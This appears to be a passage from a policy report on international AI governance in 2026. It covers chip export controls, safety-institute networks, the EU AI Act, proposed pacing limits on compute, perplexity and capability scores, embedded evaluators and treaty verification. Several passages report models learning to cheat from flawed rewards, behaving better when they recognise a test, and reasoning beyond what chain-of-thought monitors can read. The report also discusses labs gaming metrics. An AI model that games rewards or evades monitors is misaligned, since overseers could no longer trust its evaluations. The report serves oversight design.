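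The State Department said at the launch that the group was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. In a blunter speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said the United States would win the AI race, which meant having the best technology, making American-led systems "the global default" and securing the supply chains.

None of those aims concerns how dangerous the systems are. Thirty-five economies also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in June, in which they support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. It contains nothing about testing models for dangerous abilities. The working group on security could still help with safety if its members interpreted security to include work such as making model weights harder to steal.

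So far the group has spent little that outsiders can trace. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, and gave applicants eight days to respond. The public listing showed the programme's total funding as $0. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results and wanted the government to announce specific projects by the initiative's first anniversary in December 2026.

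Europe is a hesitant member. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature in June as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. French critics saw it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), a Chinese state-media article that cites Euronews. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that, before the November signing, EU governments worried about vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still reported only nine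 partners besides the United States.

Wilkinson and colleagues call Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", held together by what its members can trade rather than by shared democratic values. They cite the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks such a coalition might eventually be stronger than one based on values. That is plausible for chips and minerals, because each member can see what it gets. Restraint is harder to trade, because other countries benefit from one country's restraint whether or not they offer anything in return.

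### How chip controls are meant to preserve a lead

Export controls have far more force than these declarations because a company that violates the controls can be prosecuted. Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that controls a few of these bottlenecks can limit a rival's computing power, although it cannot stop the rival's researchers from having good ideas.

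The American rules have changed almost every year:

- In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China chips above certain levels of performance, and for the machines and expertise to make advanced chips.
- In 2023 it closed a gap through which Nvidia had sold chips redesigned to fall just below the limits. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking machines.
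- In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. It also blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allowed it again in return for 15% of the revenue.
- In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the much more powerful H200 case by case, with a cap on the volume. Trump had asked for 25% of the revenue.
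- In November 2026 it tightened the controls again.

The United States also claims authority under its export controls over many foreign products made with American technology. This is one reason allies can feel that they are subject to the policy as much as partners in it.

### Smuggling and Chinese progress

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and send them on to China with false papers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts successful smuggling, but court cases confirm at least that smuggling happens on a large scale. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case about a network that had exported or tried to export chips worth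 at least $160 million, and a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In another case, Singapore charged three men over servers worth about $390 million.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the controls have largely left legal. Renting weakens the lead that the controls are meant to preserve almost as much as smuggling does, though the United States can cut off access to a rented chip more easily than it can recover a smuggled one.

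The export controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has to rely on domestic factories that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, admitted in 2025 that its chips were a generation behind American ones.

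Export controls also help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. In *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in the Chinese edition of Science and Technology Daily, Zhang (2026) cites a June Associated Press investigation which found that the controls were helping Chinese chip companies grow and weakening Nvidia's position in China. Zhang is hardly neutral, but the mechanism makes sense. Huawei learns from customers who put up with the faults in its early chips, and a Chinese lab has little reason to do so if it can buy the best American ones.

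Forecasts don't show which effect will be stronger. InternetUA reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought China could lead in developing large language models by 2030. According to the same summary, they also expected the United States to keep its advantage in the most powerful base models, which is hard to reconcile with the first forecast.

A rough calculation converts the American advantage in hardware into an expected lead in capability. Suppose that progress depends only on computing power, and that both sides' computing power grows by a factor of g each year. A rival with 1/k of the leader's computing power would then be ln k / ln g years behind. The UN panel puts the United States' share of the largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, so k is 5. China would be about 14 months behind if computing power quadruples every year, and about 28 months behind if it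 doubles.

The actual gap between American and Chinese labs is probably three to seven months. Chinese labs must therefore be making up for much of their chip shortage through distillation, published research, efficient training, and smuggled or rented hardware. American labs also use many of their chips to serve customers, which doesn't help them train the next model. So the controls probably add to the American lead, but by much less than one would expect from the difference in hardware.

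### The network of safety institutes

Government testing institutes share methods for finding out what a model can do, which are less contested than chips. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

The members soon carried out three joint tests:

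- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. They learned that small differences in method could change the results.
- In early 2025 members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.
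- By July 2025 they had tested AI agents for leaking private data, helping with fraud and carrying out cyberattacks.

These exercises evaluated the testing methods as much as the models. This matters because two governments cannot agree on a limit if their laboratories measure the same model and get different results. The institutes have small budgets. Britain gave its institute £100 million for the first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as less than the major labs spend in a week.

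As the politics of AI changed in 2025, three bodies dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December, the network they belong to became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Much of the testing continued, and the network's technical name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in it. But a body devoted to measurement has no obvious mandate to say when a model is too dangerous to release.

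China is not a member, although it has had its own counterpart, an association of research institutions, since February 2025. The members can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. China loses a chance to shape the methods and challenge results it considers unfair, while the members learn nothing about unreleased Chinese models.

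A newer group has a more ambitious plan for testing. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a call in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. They want the framework to address loss of control as well as misuse.

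This is closer to safety cooperation than anything in Pax Silica, and three of the six governments belong to both groups. It matters more that the United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not sign. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so the only disadvantage of staying out is that others will write the first draft of the standards.

### China's organisation

In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's answer to American-led groups. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to share technology and help poorer countries build their own abilities, so like Pax Silica, it is mostly about access to AI.

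It may be unclear what members get that others do not. China's best-known models are already open to anyone with enough hardware, and China is short of advanced chips. China can still offer members training, cheap equipment, data centres and a say in the organisation's rules. That may be enough reason to join for a government that has no AI industry and sees little chance of joining an American group on good terms.

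Chinese officials criticise closed groups, which raises the question of how open their own organisation is. *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the European Commission said on 23 October 2026 that the EU had received no formal invitation to join China's organisation. The organisation is young, so this may only be an administrative delay. But if China wanted a world body, it would need members that disagree with it, and the EU would be an obvious one to invite first.

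Zhang also cites a September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which found that many middle-sized powers had not chosen a side and were taking part in several arrangements at once. In September, for example, Singapore joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Europe's rules and their reach

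The EU has no lab among the leading developers, but it has a large market and a binding law. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model or system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document how those models work. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

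| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
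| 2 December 2027 | Rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, after the 16-month deferral |

The deferral has therefore delayed the rules on ordinary high-risk uses, not the duties that matter most for frontier models.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet those duties. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the code vulnerable to political pressure, though they report that most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that reject the code still have to obey the law.

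The act has two important gaps. It largely leaves out models that a lab keeps for its own research, and a company can avoid the rules by staying out of the European market. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024 because it considered European regulation unpredictable. A lab would give up a lot of revenue by withholding its main product, so a threat to withhold is more credible for a side product or a free model.

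Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments that might have copied the act have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. They also find that critics accuse Europe of regulating an industry in which it has little stake. South Korea is a partial exception, with a broad AI law that took effect in January 2026.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

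Countries without a frontier AI developer still have assets to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany supplies ASML's optics, Japan makes chipmaking machines and chemicals, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory. The Gulf states have money and energy, and Australia has minerals.

American allies' control over parts of the chip supply chain is much more useful for supporting American policy than for opposing it. If the Dutch government threatened to stop ASML's exports unless American labs accepted outside testing, the labs would hardly be affected at first, because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. ASML also depends on American components, including the light sources in its most advanced machines, so the US government could stop production in return. South Korea could put pressure on the labs faster by withholding memory chips, but it depends on the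 United States for its defence.

Countries that take a side can also be hurt by the other side. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the company's technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

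Many governments also want AI too much to risk losing access to it. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worry has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. The EU, for example, plans up to seven very large AI computing centres and expects to choose the consortia for them in early 2027. It will presumably need American chips for these centres, so this is a bad time for a dispute with the US government.

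Middle powers probably have the most influence when they jointly make a small demand. If the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India all required the same safety test before a model could go on sale, a lab would find it cheaper to take the test once than to give up all five markets. These governments would not need to threaten anyone's chip supply to require a common test, though they could not use it to make labs slow down. However, India and Japan did not join the September call for mandatory testing.

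### Whether controls help or hurt cooperation

Amodei made the best-known safety case for export controls after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. He argued that a lead could give democracies time to use powerful AI well. On this view, each month the controls add to the lead gives American labs time they could spend on safety.

However long the lead is, the argument holds only if someone is willing to give up some of it for safety. Anthropic's training delay is a small step in that direction. The government has other plans for the lead, since Bessent wants American labs to keep it and Helberg wants to win.

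Supporters also say that controls give the United States something to bargain with. That depends on what China would have to do to have them lifted. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint 3. Suppose that controls lower China's payoff by x, and that the United States holds back. If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, China gets 5 − x from racing and 3 − x from holding back. Racing is still better by 2, so the controls don't change China's choice. If the United States lifts the controls when China holds back, China gets 5 − x from racing and 3 from holding back, so restraint is the better choice whenever x is above 2.

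The same logic applies in the assurance game, where China needed to put the chance of American restraint at two thirds before it would hold back. Controls that reduce its payoff by 1, and that end if it holds back, lower this threshold to one third. But if permanent controls convince Chinese leaders that the United States is determined to keep China down, they will think American restraint less likely and become more likely to race.

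In practice, export controls probably do more harm to a country that races than to one that holds back, because racing takes more chips. Even permanent controls may therefore slightly affect a country's choice whether to race. Lifting controls is also risky, since a country that has received a million chips can start racing again and keep them. Renting the country computing power in a data centre abroad would be a safer reward, because the owner can switch it off.

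Washington has bargained with its export controls, but for revenue and trade concessions rather than coordination on AI. It let Nvidia sell chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In autumn 2025 it suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, while China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. These deals show that controls can win concessions, that China also controls supplies others need, and that both governments care enough about trade to use up their leverage on it.

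China's behaviour partly supports both sides of the dispute. It agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel while the controls were in force, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen just after the United States had tightened them. So the controls have not removed China's reason to cooperate where cooperation requires few concessions. However, when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. If China is turning down chips to build up its own industry, it will not accept much restraint in exchange for them.

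Several developments would help to decide the question:

| What to watch | Evidence that controls help | Evidence that they hurt |
|---|---|---|
| How American labs use the lead | They slow down while it lasts | They only try to extend it |
| Chinese chips | They stay well behind, so access to American ones remains valuable | They become good enough that China no longer wants relief |
| China's demands in the AI talks | It offers tests or limits in return for chips | It refuses to discuss limits until the controls end |
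| What follows a tightening | The talks continue on schedule | China cancels AI meetings and gives the controls as its reason |
| What follows a loosening | Chinese labs catch up and China offers nothing on safety | China becomes readier to accept checks |

None of these signs is conclusive alone, because tariffs, tensions over Taiwan and rare earth prices change at the same time. China could cancel a meeting over an arms sale and blame the chip controls. An explicit offer would be more informative. If the United States offered a fixed amount of rented computing power in exchange for one specific safety measure, China's answer would show how much it values relief from the controls, and the offer would show whether Washington is willing to give up any of its lead for safety.

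## Measuring the pace of AI and checking compliance

Before the United States and China could trade computing power for restraint, they would have to quantify restraint and agree on how to check each other's compliance. Two American labs that wanted to slow down together would have to do the same. These tasks conflict because the measures that are easier to check are less informative about capability. Outsiders can count chips, but chip counts are a less useful guide every year to what a lab's models can do. The figures that track capability more closely are on the labs' own computers.

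### Training compute

Lawmakers who needed a numerical threshold have mostly chosen training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate frontier developers, set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. Before a training run starts, a lab knows roughly how much compute it will take, and outsiders can estimate the figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a lab might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 29 days.

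But labs keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Epoch AI measures these gains by combining models' capability scores with data on the compute used to train them, then statistically separating the improvement due to more compute from the improvement due to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. To keep catching the same capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by 36% every three months. Even if efficiency grew only threefold a year, the operations needed would fall to a ninth in two years.

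Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below the legal threshold. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models"), an account of an essay by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Since June, Anthropic has wanted laws with such a threshold to set it at 10²⁵ instead. At sixfold a year, that change would gain about 15 months.

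The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting this research would keep the threshold useful for longer, but it would require policing research ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

A limit on all the compute a lab uses for research would be harder to evade than a limit on a single training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because labs also need it to run experiments and generate training data. However, a lab under such a limit could use its spare chips to serve customers, then move them back to research as soon as the limit ended.

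### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to limit something closer to capability itself. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i. Then

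log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, or just loss. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39)/4 = 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.83. On average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A better model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

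In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict very large amounts of data. Progress in prediction should therefore indicate progress in AI overall. To start a shared record, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, although this gave competitors a better idea of how advanced its models were.

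According to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

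The first limit would have to come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, around March 2027. At the earlier rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

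The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also pointed out that the test text is all code, which recent models were trained on more than earlier ones.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve falls from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and 0.225 for the strongest model it uses internally. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

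Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's own models illustrate this best. The scores below, which 机器之心 gives from Kaplan's essay, come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
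|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse than it is. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so a lab would lose nothing by training its models in ways that raised the loss without harming the finished product. To look weaker on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

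The third objection, about safety, is that labs unable to improve pretraining would put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan offers some evidence that strong pretraining helps. An automated audit scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better during tests. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary.

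Pachocki has the opposite worry, because he expects that as loss falls, today's methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI has found that better-pretrained models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Whether a cap on perplexity would make AI safer therefore depends on which stage of training creates more danger, and each lab's evidence comes mainly from its own models.

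The slowdown from a cap is easier to estimate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore have removed at most about half of the progress, with a range from a quarter to almost two thirds. It would probably have removed less, because labs that could not improve pretraining would have put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models at the frontier.

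Labs' losses per token are not directly comparable if they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 0.25, its loss on that one token is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss per token is only 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and testing the models on the same text would remove another. A more confident model can also have a lower loss, and so a lower perplexity, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose one model always gives the right word a probability of 0.6. Another gives it 0.99 nine times out of ten, but the tenth time gives it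 only 0.4 and prefers a wrong word. The second model's average loss is 0.10, compared with 0.51 for the first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a general result of this kind.

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap would still do some good. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect auditors to notice the worst attempts at gaming, after which the labs could improve the standard. They worry more about overhang, the progress that labs would discover but not use while the cap lasted. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a lab that waited six months could then get about 2.4 times as much out of the same chips, and one jump would undo much of the delay. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit research on pretraining as well. It also notes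 that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a lab had crossed the limit.

Pachocki and Kaplan could probably agree on a set of measures, because Pachocki never meant to rely on perplexity alone and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. But neither has proposed a number at which his own company would stop.

### Test scores

Kaplan would add the capability index to the list of things to watch. Single tests become too easy too quickly to serve this purpose. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, after which labs stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

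An index avoids this by combining tests of different difficulty. It assumes that a model with capability C scores about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, researchers can find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results. This puts an easy exam from 2020 and a hard one from 2026 on the same scale. Epoch AI used its index to show that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

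The index is better suited to limiting how capable models may become than how fast they may improve. A rule that no lab may exceed 190 points assumes only that a higher score means a more capable model, while a rule that no lab may gain more than ten points a year also assumes that ten points mean the same at 130 as at 180, which nobody has shown. Online notes titled *Epoch AI* explain that Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's own unpublished tests, so nobody can compare its scores directly with Epoch's public ones. A treaty would need tests that both sides accept and that neither side's models have been trained on.

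A lab also learns a model's score only after training it, so a limit on the score can restrict only how the lab uses the model. But researchers can forecast loss before an expensive run begins, which is the best argument for keeping perplexity in the mixture.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason for pacing, so an agreement could try to limit it directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks the first two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

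The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI does 80% of the tasks in a project ten times as fast, and people do the remaining 20% at the old pace, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of 3.6. If AI does 95% of the tasks, the speed-up is 6.9. Most of the acceleration comes as people hand over the last few tasks, so a lab might report slow, steady growth in AI's share while its research was accelerating sharply.

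METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress itself in a November report on Anthropic, whose public version contains redactions. The report, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With a range that wide, METR could not have told whether Anthropic was obeying a rule against more than doubling the pace. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from increasing.

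### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these measures except training compute depend on information that a lab can withhold. Embedded evaluators solve part of this problem by working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They can then report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises.

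Before 2026, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A lab may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model does not cover. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if labs accept its argument. But OpenAI's account of the attack supports it.

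Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations that start from the developer's own safety claims. Evaluators try to verify or disprove these claims, then publish the result. For example, a lab might claim that a monitor reviews everything its agents do on internal systems. An evaluator could pick a random sample of the agents' actions and look for each one in the monitor's records. Evaluators could also check promises about pace. Someone who has read Anthropic's planning documents since the summer could say whether the company delayed its next model by six weeks, and someone with access to its computers could see whether it kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

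Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than other labs have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members, who can publish their findings without a company veto. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised similar access and published principles for outside assessments, though the White House accord does not require this much of either company.

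Such evaluators' independence depends largely on who pays them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude, because in December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt it. An Accenture evaluator who found Claude unsafe would hurt a product that colleagues sell. METR looks more independent, but six people cannot watch everything in a company with thousands of employees, and they need the company's permission to stay.

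American bank supervision offers a tested model for evaluating AI labs. Federal examiners have worked inside the largest banks for decades, and a bank cannot dismiss them or withhold its books. Banks pay for much of this supervision, but the government sets the fees. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. None of these protections exists yet for evaluators in AI labs.

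Even with all of them, examiners miss problems. About 65 examiners from one agency were working at JPMorgan in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on positions whose size the agency had not understood. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found serious weaknesses, but 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when the bank collapsed in March 2023. Access was not enough there without someone willing to make the bank act. Embedded evaluators at AI labs have no power to stop a training run, so for now their influence comes from what they publish.

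### Checks between states

Washington and Beijing would each want evidence that the other could not easily fake, so a report by the other country's evaluators, such as METR's on Anthropic or a Chinese institute's on DeepSeek, would not reassure them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six, because any one of them could reveal the violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though Baker and colleagues point out that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

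Inspectors would have to establish that a country has no large undeclared data centres and that the declared ones are used only as their owners say. Satellites help find undeclared sites. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that analysts can see from space. Efficiency gains also undermine this method. If such a site can train a certain model in a month today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same job would take about 17,000 chips and 23 megawatts one year from now, and 2,800 chips and 4 megawatts two years from now, which is as much power as many ordinary buildings use.

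AI progress is less likely to make records of chips obsolete. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so an agency could register each one as it left the factory and later check a random sample to see whether the chips were where their owners said. If a share m of the chips is missing, a random check of n chips finds at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With 1% missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the country has ten thousand chips or ten million. But nobody kept such a register for the millions of chips already sold, and smugglers have moved many of those. Chinese factories would also have to join, which would give foreign inspectors an exact measure of how well China's chip industry was doing.

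Some ways of checking a chip's location don't require a site visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's message is at most 750 kilometres away. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software to locate its chips. The method shows which region a chip is in, but not what it is computing.

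The hardest part of checking compliance is finding out what a chip computes without learning its owner's secrets. In the design researchers discuss most, a device on the data centre's cables records short digital fingerprints of the work passing through. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a file, but an altered file would no longer match it. Inspectors later choose a few fingerprints at random, and the developer loads the matching files into a sealed computer that both governments have examined. The computer repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result matches and whether the work was of a permitted kind, so the inspectors never see the model. The sampling formula for chips also applies to the fingerprints.

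Identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips because of rounding, so a checker has to tell rounding differences from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) made progress on this for models that are answering users. It has a trusted copy of the model repeat the answers with the same random choices and measures how far its results diverge from the original's. This also helps to check limits on training, because a chip shown to have spent the day answering users could not have spent it on training.

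Both governments would have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. A chip that can be used to monitor its owner might also contain a mechanism that lets a rival switch it off, and no government wants a rival to have that power over its hospitals or army. Monitoring devices outside the chip are less worrying because both sides can open and inspect them, and the owner can remove them if the agreement ends.

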